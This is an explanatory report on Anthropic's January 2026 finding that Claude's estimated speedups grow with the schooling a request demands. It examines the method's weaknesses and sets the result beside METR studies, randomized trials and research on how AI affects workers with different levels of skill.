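# Anthropic's finding that AI time savings grow with task complexity and education

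## What did Anthropic measure, and what did it find?

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, speeds up work more when the work demands more education. On requests that take a high-school education to understand, people using Claude finished about 9 times faster than a professional would have without it, compared with about 12 times faster on requests that take a college education. These figures are estimates rather than timed measurements. Claude read samples of real conversations and estimated how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken without.

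The figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which the company has tracked since early 2025 what people use Claude for. Two of its studies matter most here. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory (November 25, 2025), introduced the method for estimating time and applied it to 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, a chat product used mostly by individuals. *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), kept that method almost unchanged and added measures of education and success. The education result comes only from this second report.

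Their sample was also much larger, with a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from the API, the programming interface that mostly businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All of the data dates from November 13 to 20, 2025. Most of the conversations ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the summary Anthropic (2026) published alongside the report. The same model did the classifying, so it was mostly assessing its own work.

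### From a conversation to a speedup

Anthropic starts by asking Claude two questions about each conversation. The first is how many hours a "competent professional" would need to do what Claude did. Claude has to assume that the professional already has all the necessary knowledge, background and tools. It writes a few sentences of reasoning and then gives a number, which is the human-alone time.

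The second question is how many minutes the user spent completing the task with Claude. The prompt lists the factors to consider: the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic typing speeds, and the time spent reading replies, thinking, checking the output and trying again. Claude may also count time the user spent outside the conversation, such as running code, but only if it bears directly on the task. Work the user did later, such as correcting a draft the next morning, does not appear in the transcript, and Anthropic gives this as one reason its estimates of time savings may be too high.

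One answer describes an imagined expert, and the other describes the actual user. A student who would have struggled for a whole day with a statistics problem therefore counts as saving only the hour or so that a statistician would have needed. The comparison can also overstate savings, because it treats Claude's output as equal in quality to the professional's.

Anthropic next matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the work activities of each occupation. The most common task in the January sample was "modifying software to correct errors", with 6% of Claude.ai conversations. This matching lets Anthropic group conversations by kind of work without anyone reading them individually. Anthropic also drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations to protect privacy. When Appel and colleagues compared speedup with education, they used only tasks with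 at least 100 conversations to reduce noise.

The speedup is the time a task takes a human alone divided by the time it takes with AI. If a task drops from an hour to ten minutes, the speedup is 6x. The November study mostly uses the share of time saved, which is 1 minus 1/speedup, so a 6x speedup saves 83% of the time. The two measures are easy to confuse. In the study's overview, speeding up tasks "by about 80%" means saving about 80% of the time, which is a speedup of about 5x.

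Claude separately estimates how many years of schooling a person would need to understand what the user wrote. Twelve years represents a finished high-school education and sixteen a college degree. The estimate describes the request, not the user, whose schooling Anthropic does not know. For example, a teenager who pastes in a contract and asks about the liability clause gets a high score. The January finding therefore compares kinds of work rather than graduates with non-graduates.

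Anthropic calls its new measures "directionally accurate", meaning that a higher score indicates more of what is being measured, even if the exact number is wrong. To check the measures, its researchers compared Claude's answers with those of a human reader on a small set of conversations that users had agreed to share. They also compared the education scores with data on workers' education and found that occupations whose tasks score higher generally have more workers with a bachelor's degree. They suspect that Claude somewhat underestimates the years of schooling for many tasks.

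### How much savings vary from task to task

The November study found an average time saving of 80% on tasks that would have taken a professional an average of 1.4 hours. Savings for most O*NET tasks were between 50% and 95%, most often between 80% and 90%.

Checking diagnostic images was at the low end, saving 20% of the time, or a 1.25x speedup. Anthropic suggests this is because experts already do it quickly. Dealing with hardware problems saved 56%, and healthcare assistance saved 90%. Compiling information from reports saved about 95%, or a 20x speedup, since Claude reads and extracts text far faster than any person. The most extreme case was curriculum development, where users took 11 minutes to finish work that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours.

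A modest difference in the percentage of time saved can mean a large difference in speedup. Going from 80% to 95% raises the speedup from 5x to 20x.

The November study gives no figures by education, but its result on task length points the same way. Across the major groups of occupations, the average hourly wage rises with the estimated time a person would need to do the tasks without AI, with a correlation of 0.8 (1 would be a perfect straight line). The management tasks people brought to Claude would take about two hours without AI and the legal tasks 1.8 hours, while food preparation, repair and transport tasks would take half an hour or less. This does not by itself show that Claude sped up better-paid work more, since a two-hour task and a half-hour task can both shrink by 80%.

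### The education gradient

Appel and colleagues compared the average speedup of each O*NET task with the average years of schooling its requests demanded. On Claude.ai, tasks at 12 years of schooling had a speedup of 9x and tasks at 16 years had one of 12x, an average increase of about 0.75 in the speedup factor per extra year. The comparison does not control for other variables, such as occupation or task length, so it cannot show that the difficulty of the request causes the larger speedup.

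In the report, Claude put requests for help with developing and debugging software at 13.8 years of schooling, 3.3 hours for a professional alone and 15.8 minutes with AI. For help with personal life and everyday tasks, the figures were 9.1 years, 1.8 hours and 14.7 minutes. Dividing the average times gives a speedup of about 12.5x for software and 7x for everyday life. The time with AI is similar for both, so nearly all of the difference in speedup comes from the time a professional would need alone, which Claude has to imagine.

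The speedup was higher on the API than on Claude.ai at every level of schooling. Across the whole sample, API tasks averaged 1.7 hours for a person alone and 5 minutes with AI, a speedup of about 20x. On Claude.ai, the averages were 3.1 hours and 15.4 minutes, or about 12x. Appel and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Businesses may choose tasks for the API that suit automation. An API record also contains just one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so it leaves out any further time a person spent before or after. If the second reason is right, part of the API's lead is an artifact of how Anthropic collects the data.

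All the January speedups are well above the 5x that November's average saving implies, and Anthropic does not explain the gap. The human-alone time more than doubled between the two studies, from 1.4 to 3.1 hours, which may partly reflect how each study averaged. The November study took the median estimate for each O*NET task, which a few very long tasks cannot shift. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January release describes the human-alone time for each task as a mean, which such tasks pull upward, though the release also contains medians. It is unclear whether Anthropic used means or medians to calculate the 9x and 12x speedups, so the gap is not evidence that Claude became twice as useful within a few weeks.

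The apparent size of the education gradient also depends on the scale. The table shows the two January speedups applied to a task that would take a professional three hours.

| | High-school level (12 years) | College level (16 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 9x | 12x |
| Share of time saved | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| Time saved | 160 minutes | 165 minutes |
| Time left | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

The college-level speedup is a third higher, but the share of time saved is less than three percentage points higher, which few people would notice in a working day. The time left over is a quarter smaller, which matters to someone who does such tasks one after another and wants to know how many will fit into an afternoon. All three comparisons are correct and describe the same two numbers, so a headline that gives only one will make the difference sound either dramatic or trivial.

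The table holds task length fixed, but real tasks vary in length. Claude estimated that the software requests saved about three hours each and the everyday ones about an hour and a half. Work that required more education saved much more time per conversation, mainly because the tasks were longer.

### More complex work fails more often

A fast answer is of little use if it is wrong, so Appel and colleagues had Claude judge whether it had completed what the user asked. It judged that it had succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations. The rate was 70% for tasks that need less than a high-school education, such as answering basic questions about products, and 66% for college-level tasks, such as developing an analysis plan.

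Four points is a small drop over such a range of difficulty. Schooling is also only a rough guide to where Claude fails. Claude succeeded on 61% of the software requests, at 13.8 years of schooling, which is below its rate for college-level work in general. It succeeded on 78% of the everyday requests.

Task length makes more difference, at least on the API, where the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of more than five hours. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined so slowly that Appel and colleagues had to extend the line to about 19 hours to reach 50%. They suggest the decline is slower because users in a chat break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way.

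For comparison, Anthropic cites METR, a research organization that gives AI models a fixed set of software tasks and measures how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. METR's figure for Sonnet 4.5 was about 2 hours. METR chooses its test tasks, whereas Claude's users choose their own and may well leave out the ones they expect Claude to fail. Success rates from real use can therefore be higher than they would be across all the work people might give the model.

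AI speeds up college-level tasks more but also fails at them more often, so the gradient could in principle disappear once failures are counted. Appel and colleagues tried leaving out tasks with low success rates and discounting each speedup by the chance of success. The gradient remained in both cases, although Anthropic acknowledges that it was "in weaker form".

Appel and colleagues do not print the discounted figures, but they can be roughly calculated. To estimate the effect on economic growth, Appel and colleagues multiply the natural logarithm of the speedup by the success rate. The logarithm makes a doubling count the same wherever it starts. This gives 0.70 × ln 9 = 1.54 for the high-school level and 0.66 × ln 12 = 1.64 for the college level. The 70% is the rate for tasks below high-school level, used here because Anthropic states no rate for exactly 12 years of education. The college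 level would stay ahead unless the high-school rate were about 75% or more. Accounting for success rates cuts the college level's lead in log speedup by about half, from 13% to 7%.

Other ways of counting failure weaken the finding. If a failed conversation saves no time, the expected saving is 0.70 × 88.9%, or 62.2%, at the high-school level and 0.66 × 91.7%, or 60.5%, at the college level, which reverses the order. (The two would be about equal if the high-school success rate were 68%.) If the user loses the time spent with Claude after a failure and must also do the whole task alone, the gradient disappears, with an overall speedup of about 2.4x at both levels.

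These assumptions are probably too harsh, since a conversation that Claude marks as a failure may still give the user a partial solution. The logarithmic version may be too mild. The right assumption depends on how much a failure sets the user back, which Anthropic has not measured.

### Later reports

Anthropic has published two further reports in the series, and neither gives a new estimate of the gradient in its main text. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) covers conversations from February 5 to 12, when requests on Claude.ai were slightly simpler than before. The average schooling needed had fallen from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need to do the task alone had fallen by about two minutes. More casual users had joined, and students in some countries were on winter break. The stronger Opus models also now handled about half of the conversations on paid accounts.

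In June Anthropic changed how it collects the data, because so much of Claude's use had moved from chats to long tasks that it carries out largely by itself. That report describes the education measure as a "reading level" of the text, which is what Claude had been estimating all along. It also mentions that prompts are often terse and informal. A short, casual request for difficult programming could therefore get a lower score than the difficulty of the work warrants.

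## Do the estimates show a real difference in time saved?

A speedup can rise because a task takes longer without AI or because it takes less time with AI. In the averages that Appel and colleagues give, software tasks are 83% longer than everyday requests without AI and 7% longer with it. Software's higher speedup, about 12.5x against 7.3x, therefore comes entirely from the time without AI, which nobody observed.

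These are ratios of averages, and the two kinds of request do not correspond exactly to the high-school and college levels. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a user spends about a quarter of an hour writing a request, reading the reply and asking for a change or two, whether the result replaces two hours of work or three. If most conversations are like this, time savings rise with education largely because the tasks would take longer without AI.

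An error that inflates every speedup by the same proportion would not affect the comparison. If the true speedups were 4.5x and 6x, the speedup for college-level work would still be a third larger. Only errors that differ between simple and demanding work could distort the comparison, and few of the available checks can detect those.

### Checks on the human-alone time

Anthropic tested whether the wording of the question changes Claude's answer by trying several versions on 1,800 conversations. One version referred to an "employee with appropriate skills" and another to a competent "human worker". The estimates from different versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. Claude's answers are therefore stable, but they could still all be too high or too low.

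Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had three models from different companies estimate how long an engineer without AI would need for each of 7,524 code changes in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models' estimates correlated at 0.95 to 0.98, so they ranked the changes similarly by length, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. That disagreement is more of a problem for the size of the speedups than for the gradient, which depends on relative lengths.

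Anthropic also compared Claude's estimates with the recorded completion times of 1,000 software tickets from open-source projects. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse. On a logarithmic scale, which takes account of the size of differences as well as their order, the correlations were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Squaring these shows that Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation and the developers' for about 45%. Showing Claude ten tickets with their true times raised its logarithmic correlation only to 0.48 and lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

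In some respects this test was harder than estimating times for the Economic Index, where Claude reads the whole conversation and reasons before it answers. In the test, Claude saw only a title and a description and had to answer with just a number, while the developers knew the code.

On the tickets, Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so its estimates were closer together than the true times. Speedups could therefore increase more with complexity than the estimates suggest. Suppose a simple task takes one hour without AI and a complex one takes four, and each takes 15 minutes with AI. The true speedups are 4x and 16x, but if Claude estimates 1.5 and 3 hours without AI, they appear to be 6x and 12x.

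That argument assumes that Claude makes the same kind of error in ordinary conversations and that it estimates the time with AI accurately. The ticket test covered only work without AI. If Claude also underestimates how long users spend on longer tasks with AI, the true gradient could be flatter than the published one.

A test on software tickets also cannot show whether the errors in Claude's estimates vary with education, since all the tickets come from one field. Claude might judge programming time fairly well but overestimate how long a lawyer needs for a contract clause, or underestimate how long a parent needs to plan a week of meals. Either error would make time savings appear to rise more steeply with education, without changing the test's results.

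*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison that is not limited to software. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to compare each occupation's tasks in pairs and pick the one that takes longer each time someone does it. It then combined the resulting order with survey data on how often workers do each task, and required the total time to fit a seven-hour day. The resulting task lengths had a rank correlation of 0.54 with Claude's estimates of how long a human would take alone.

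This is moderate support, because the new lengths describe a typical instance of a task at work, while Claude's describe the part of it that people brought to a chat. Both also rely on a language model to judge how long tasks take, although 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations ranked their tasks in a broadly similar order to the researchers' method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used comparisons because, in early trials, a model asked directly for durations gave answers that added up to more hours than people work. Direct estimates like Claude's may therefore be too high in general.

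### Checks on the education measure

Occupations with higher education scores generally have more graduates. This check uses degree figures from US survey data for 2022 and 2023, which do not depend on Claude. The published chart sorts the data into 20 equal groups and shows only each group's average, which makes the relationship look tidier than it is for individual occupations.

This supports using the score to rank occupations. It gives less support for using the score on single requests, where it also depends on what the user wants to produce. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that prompts leading to academic papers required more than 16 years of schooling on average, and those leading to recipes fewer than 10. Academic papers and recipes also differ in many other ways, including how long they take to write.

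Claude also judges both the level of schooling a task involves and the time a person would need without AI from the same text. This could bias the results, though nobody has shown that it does. If technical vocabulary leads Claude to overestimate both, the two scores will rise together even where the real times do not. Anthropic's test of different wordings could not reveal this, because it changed the question but kept the same conversations.

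*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found a related weakness in models' predictions of how long they themselves will take. On pairs of tasks chosen so that apparent complexity was misleading, GPT-5 picked the right order only 18% of the time, well below chance. This is only an analogy, because models' training data includes a lot about how long people's work takes and little about the models' own speed.

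The wage data partly address the worry. In the November study, occupation groups with longer estimated tasks also had higher wages, which come from government statistics. But Claude also assigned each conversation to an occupation, and it may have given a lawyer's task a longer estimate than a cook's simply because of the occupation.

### What a conversation leaves out

Claude has to guess how much work a user did outside the chat. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract may spend half an hour checking the summary against the original.

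Even a small underestimate of the time spent with AI would affect the gradient if demanding work needs more checking. If each software request took 11 more minutes of testing than Claude assumed, and the everyday requests took no extra time, both groups would have a speedup of 7.3x. For a three-hour task, five extra minutes would reduce a 12x speedup to 9x.

Some evidence suggests that users put more effort into better-paid work. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations in the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those in the worst-paid third. Turns don't measure time directly, and the data come from a later period with different products. Still, the finding fits poorly with the idea that every task takes about 15 minutes with AI.

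People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to speed up, as Anthropic acknowledges. Speedups would therefore probably be lower than these estimates across all the work people could have brought. This selection could create a gradient if people are choosier about demanding tasks, but not if it is equally strong at every level.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 498 participants could choose whether to use a chatbot for small tasks. They used it on 38% of the easy versions, such as adding 27 and 56. The chatbot saved no measurable time. If people use AI out of habit for trivial tasks and more deliberately for hard ones, the lower end of the gradient will contain more uses that save little time. Part of the gradient would then reflect users' choices rather than how much Claude speeds up each kind of work.

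The professional Claude imagines may also work at a different speed from the person who would have done the task. A lawyer who has drafted the same type of contract for ten years works faster than Claude estimates and so saves less time, while an amateur works more slowly and saves more.

The mix of users may differ by type of task. Claude judged that users could have completed 96% of the personal-life requests without it, but only 82% of the software requests. If more of the people asking for technical help are from outside the field, the estimates understate how much more time they save on complex tasks. Specialists would have the opposite effect, and Anthropic does not know how many users belong to each group.

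### METR's version of the same measurement

METR has applied the same ratio where it could measure more of the inputs. In February 2026, it reported on 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced the month before with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR asked GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced software engineer would have needed without AI, and to count failed or abandoned work as zero. It calculated the time with AI from the transcripts' timestamps, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message.

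The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x across the seven people. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became. It had only 34 human estimates to check GPT-5's against. The two sets correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but GPT-5's estimates were typically off by a factor of two to three, and usually too high. Several staff members also estimated their own speedups for a few days, and every estimate was lower than the figure METR had calculated from the transcripts.

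METR also warns against applying a speedup on AI-assisted tasks to a whole job. A researcher who codes four times faster for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done. The person with the highest speedup typically ran more than two agents at once, and METR could not tell whether the additional output was worth as much.

METR did not score the tasks by education, so its study is evidence about the method, not about whether time savings grow with education. It shows that double-digit speedups can appear even with a better measure of the time spent with AI, and that the researchers who calculated them did not take them at face value.

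### Tasks people would not have done without AI

One METR staff member looked back at eight code changes and judged that the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. Those changes made up about 47% of the estimated time a person would have needed to make all eight without AI. If nobody would have built a tool by hand, a 10x speedup in building it may be accurate, but it does not free up the hours it appears to save.

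In May 2026, METR set out how such task substitution affects measures of "uplift", the factor by which AI raises productivity. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work a person would do anyway. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work a person now does would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more the person's output is worth. METR argues that they normally fall in this order:

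uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making code changes. Each takes an hour, so the engineer does four of each. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still splits the day evenly, the engineer produces four documents and eight code changes.

The old tasks took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 1.33x. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI and now take eight, an uplift of 1.5x. To measure value, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of code changes and takes the square root, which rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41x. The measures differ more when AI has a larger effect. In METR's second case, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

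| | Code changes 2x faster | Code changes 5x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| Uplift in value | 1.41x | 2.24x |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5x | 3x |

The old-task measure understates the benefit of AI because it misses the gain from shifting time toward work that AI has sped up. The new-task measure overstates the benefit because it counts hours that the person would never have spent without AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this ordering for people who divide their time to get the most value from it, assuming that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. METR notes that real people misjudge how much AI helps them, which can reverse the order.

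For some tasks, the overstatement has no upper limit. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks", work that people rarely did when it took a long time but do often once it is quick. One of the two authors began using Claude Code to build personal apps that would previously have taken him months. He had built almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

Anthropic's speedups describe tasks people do with AI, so they belong with the new-task measure. They are narrower than that measure because they leave out everything people do without AI. Grouping conversations by O*NET task does not solve the problem, as METR points out, because each O*NET task covers many different pieces of work. For example, the memos people ask Claude to write may be quite different from the memos they used to write themselves.

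Substitution could also steepen the gradient, though this is again an inference. Someone who would never spend five hours on a custom budgeting tool may spend 15 minutes on one. Long tasks are the most likely to be worth doing only with AI, and they also produce the higher speedups. The 12x speedup may still be a fair estimate for those tasks, but it is a poor guide to how much time college-level workers have gained.

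A METR survey fits this account. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median estimate for speed was 3x, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question. The sample was not representative, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff, who knew of its earlier findings on overconfidence, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

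### What timed experiments add

An experiment can time people working with and without AI, so it doesn't rely on an imagined professional. Anthropic cites earlier randomized trials in which AI saved 56%, 40%, 26% and 14% of the time, or speedups between about 2.3x and 1.2x, and one in which AI slowed people down. The trials mostly used older models, but they included work that doesn't appear in a chat transcript.

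The slowdown comes from a METR trial that is now mainly of historical interest. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of February to June 2025. They also overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to be careful with surveys.

METR (2026) began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them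 without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record.

Selection thus worked in opposite directions in the two kinds of study. METR's trial lost many of the tasks that AI speeds up most, while Claude's users bring it those tasks. This helps explain why one method gives a speedup of about 1.2x and the other gives 12x for software work in the same few months.

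The experiments by Yu and colleagues come closer to testing whether time savings grow with task complexity. They randomly assigned 1,001 people to do short tasks either alone or with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and timed them. Each task had an easy and a harder version. On the easy versions, AI slowed people down from 60 seconds to 70. Across all tasks, the average fell from 94 seconds to 86 with AI, a difference too small to be statistically significant. If both versions were equally common, the average for the harder ones would have fallen from about 127 seconds to 102, a speedup of roughly 1.25x. Of the six tasks that AI clearly sped up, five were harder versions.

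The likely reason is that using AI adds a fixed amount of time to a task. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, nearly as long as doing an easy task by hand. This fixed time would also produce higher speedups for longer tasks in Anthropic's data. But the harder versions were mostly just longer, for example asking for five synonyms for "enjoy" instead of one, and every task took less than five minutes. AI also slowed people down on some of the harder versions, including a longer ethical dilemma.

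In another experiment, time savings did not rise steadily with task complexity. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age people in the UK three tasks of increasing complexity. ChatGPT saved them 134 seconds on an email, 235 on a policy assessment and 101 on a text comprehension task. These savings are measured in seconds rather than as a share of task time, so they depend partly on how long each task was.

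Neither experiment varied how much education the tasks required. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomized trial that compares workers with more and less education, but on the same kind of task. A direct test of Anthropic's finding on education would time similar people with and without AI on tasks that take equally long by hand but require different amounts of education.

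## What would it mean for workers?

Even if Claude speeds up demanding work more, the people who do that work for a living may not gain the most. The link between education and time savings comes from comparing tasks rather than people. When people do the same task, several experiments suggest that the less skilled workers gain the most.

### Novices and experts on the same task

The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,200 customer-support agents at a business software company. From late 2020, the company gave agents an assistant that used an early OpenAI GPT model. It read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't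 yet have it.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced resolved about 30% more, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Newcomers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience who didn't. The economists think this happened because the model had learned from the chats of the company's best agents and passed their methods on to beginners.

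The model is now several generations old, and customer support is a narrow kind of work. Still, the result is compatible with Anthropic's, as a hypothetical numerical example shows.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task | 60 minutes cut to 6 (10x) | 40 minutes cut to 5 (8x) |
| Complex task | 240 minutes cut to 16 (15x) | 120 minutes cut to 12 (10x) |

Suppose a novice and an expert both get a larger speedup from AI on complex tasks than on simple ones, as in Anthropic's data, and the novice gets a larger speedup than the expert on either kind of task, as in customer support. If novices do only the simple tasks and experts only the complex ones, both groups could still get the same speedup, say 10 times.

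Anthropic's method compares every user with a competent professional, so it would give the novice's complex task a speedup of 7.5x (120 minutes divided by 16) instead of 15x.

In the 2026 trial mentioned earlier, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, adults with more and less schooling worked on the same business problem, some with AI and some without. The more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher without AI, but only 0.14 higher with it. The problem required no specialist knowledge, so the result may not carry over to legal or medical work.

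AI does not always help weaker performers most. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor. Businesses that had been doing well improved, while struggling ones did worse. The owners had to decide which advice to follow, and that takes more judgment than approving a suggested reply to a customer.

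### Does AI add to skilled work or take it over?

Faster skilled work can raise skilled workers' pay. If a lawyer can draft four contracts in the time one used to take, and clients still want a lawyer to decide what goes into them, an hour of the lawyer's judgment is worth more. Economists call a technology skill-biased when it raises demand for skilled workers relative to others, and many of them think computers did so in the late twentieth century. But if clients come to trust Claude's drafts, the same speedup could take away the part of the job that required a law degree. More people could do the work that was left, and it would probably pay less.

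Peter McCrory, one of the January report's lead authors, has argued for the more hopeful reading. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), he says Claude can summarize research in minutes, but the summary's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. Claude's lower success rate on college-level tasks fits this view. But the argument relies on Claude making mistakes that an expert can catch, so it gets weaker as models become more reliable.

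Usage patterns do not clearly show whether Claude is replacing skilled work or assisting with it. Appel and colleagues count a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task with little further involvement, and as augmented when the user works on it with Claude or learns from it. On Claude.ai, 45% of conversations were automated and 52% augmented. The automated share barely varies with the level of education a request calls for, on either Claude.ai or the API. It should be higher for more demanding requests if Claude were mainly taking over skilled work. Claude.ai users let Claude make slightly more of the decisions on complex tasks, though.

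### Removing the tasks that Claude does

Appel and colleagues also calculated what would be left of each job without the tasks people bring to Claude. They needed the education level of every task in O*NET, which the database does not provide, so they trained a model to predict years of schooling from a task's wording, using the education level of each occupation as the target.

A task gets a high education score if it resembles the tasks of highly educated occupations, even if it belongs to a less educated one. For example, legal secretaries are assigned 12 years of education, but their task of searching databases for relevant laws and court decisions gets 17.7 years because lawyers and paralegals do similar work. The education gradient is based on a separate set of scores, which come from Claude's reading of users' requests.

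Weighted by employment, the average task in the US economy needs 13.2 years of schooling by this measure. Tasks that appear in the Claude.ai data average 14.4 years, roughly an associate's degree, so removing them would lower the average for the remaining work. If they made up a quarter of all work, for instance, the rest would average 12.8 years.

Technical writers are one of the occupations that lose skilled work. The tasks Claude does include analyzing developments in a field to decide what needs revising (18.7 years of education) and reviewing published materials to recommend changes (16.4 years). The writers keep tasks such as drawing sketches (13.6 years) and observing production and experiments (13.5 years). Weighted equally, all four tasks average about 15.6 years, and the two the writers keep average about 13.6.

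The effect is the reverse for real estate managers. Claude takes on routine administration, such as maintaining sales records (12.8 years) and checking rents against market rates (12.6 years). Managers still have to secure loans, negotiate with architecture firms and meet with boards, so the average level of their work rises.

Appel and colleagues use a framework from *Expertise* (2025), by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, to predict pay and employment. Removing the expert tasks from an occupation opens it to more people, so wages fall and employment rises. Removing the simpler tasks leaves work that fewer people can do, so wages rise and employment falls. Under this framework, there would be more technical writers, earning less, and fewer real estate managers, earning more.

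Appel and colleagues warn that their education measure differs from Autor and Thompson's measure of expertise. Connecting wires to circuit breakers takes expertise but little formal schooling, so it would count as expert work by Autor and Thompson's measure but low-skill work by the education measure. They also cite a 2020 study by Michael Webb, who found that employment and wages both fell in an occupation after patents appeared for technologies that automate its tasks, which is a worse outcome for workers than either of Autor and Thompson's cases.

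The calculation also treats a task as gone once it appears often enough in the Claude data, even if Claude frequently fails at it. But a technical writer who can review a manual in an hour instead of a day may review more manuals. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on whether demand for a task grows as it gets faster. The calculation also doesn't use speedups, so it would give the same answer if they did not rise with education. It supports the claim that people use Claude for the more skilled parts of many jobs, but not that those parts speed up more.

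How much a job changes also depends on how much of the worker's time each task takes. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the Claude data, but Claude usually succeeds at the one that takes the most time, reading and entering data from documents. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear in the data, but Claude cannot do the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

### Which users get more out of Claude?

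If using AI well is a skill, people who have it will gain more, whatever their education. In its March report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Among conversations about the same narrow task, the difference was about 3 points, and it was about 4 after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use. These differences are similar in size to the four-point drop in success between the simplest tasks and college-level ones.

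The users who had signed up earlier also made more demanding requests. The schooling needed to understand a prompt rose by almost a year for each year since sign-up, so easier requests don't explain these users' higher success rate.

Experienced users may have learned from practice, but Anthropic cannot rule out that they were better at using Claude from the start. Many early adopters had technical backgrounds, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to separate learning from selection.

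The June data suggest that people stay involved when they use Claude for well-paid work. Conversations in the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many user turns as those in the worst-paid third, and 1.34 times as much output from Claude per turn. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude adds to skilled labor more than it replaces it, since users did not do less when Claude did more.

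But how involved people stay depends heavily on the product. In Claude's chat and Cowork products, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. Similar requests in Claude Code typically involved a single human prompt. If well-paid work moves to products like Claude Code, the extra rounds may disappear.

Better-educated users might also get more from Claude because they write more sophisticated prompts. In the January data, the average education levels of prompts and replies were closely correlated across 117 countries (0.925). Appel and colleagues suggest that the way people prompt Claude determines how effective it can be. But a demanding question usually needs a demanding answer, whoever asks it, so the correlation does not show that more sophisticated prompts get better help.

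In June, Anthropic found that Claude's replies were written at a level about one year of schooling above the prompts. This is consistent with the January result, since the two levels can rise together while one stays higher. The gap was 2.6 years for images and graphics and about zero for academic papers. Part of the gap may come from tone, since Claude answers even casual requests in polished prose. Neither report measured whether people with less schooling found the replies less useful.

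### What employers report

Anthropic's own workforce is an early example of what can happen when a company uses AI heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior staff made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that this share fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and 2026, while the junior share of all technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. Hiring managers had also begun to put more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise.

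The number of junior employees may have grown even though their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Anthropic had tripled in size over the previous year and was still adding technical jobs, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If the technical staff had also tripled, the number of junior employees would have doubled. But in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI.

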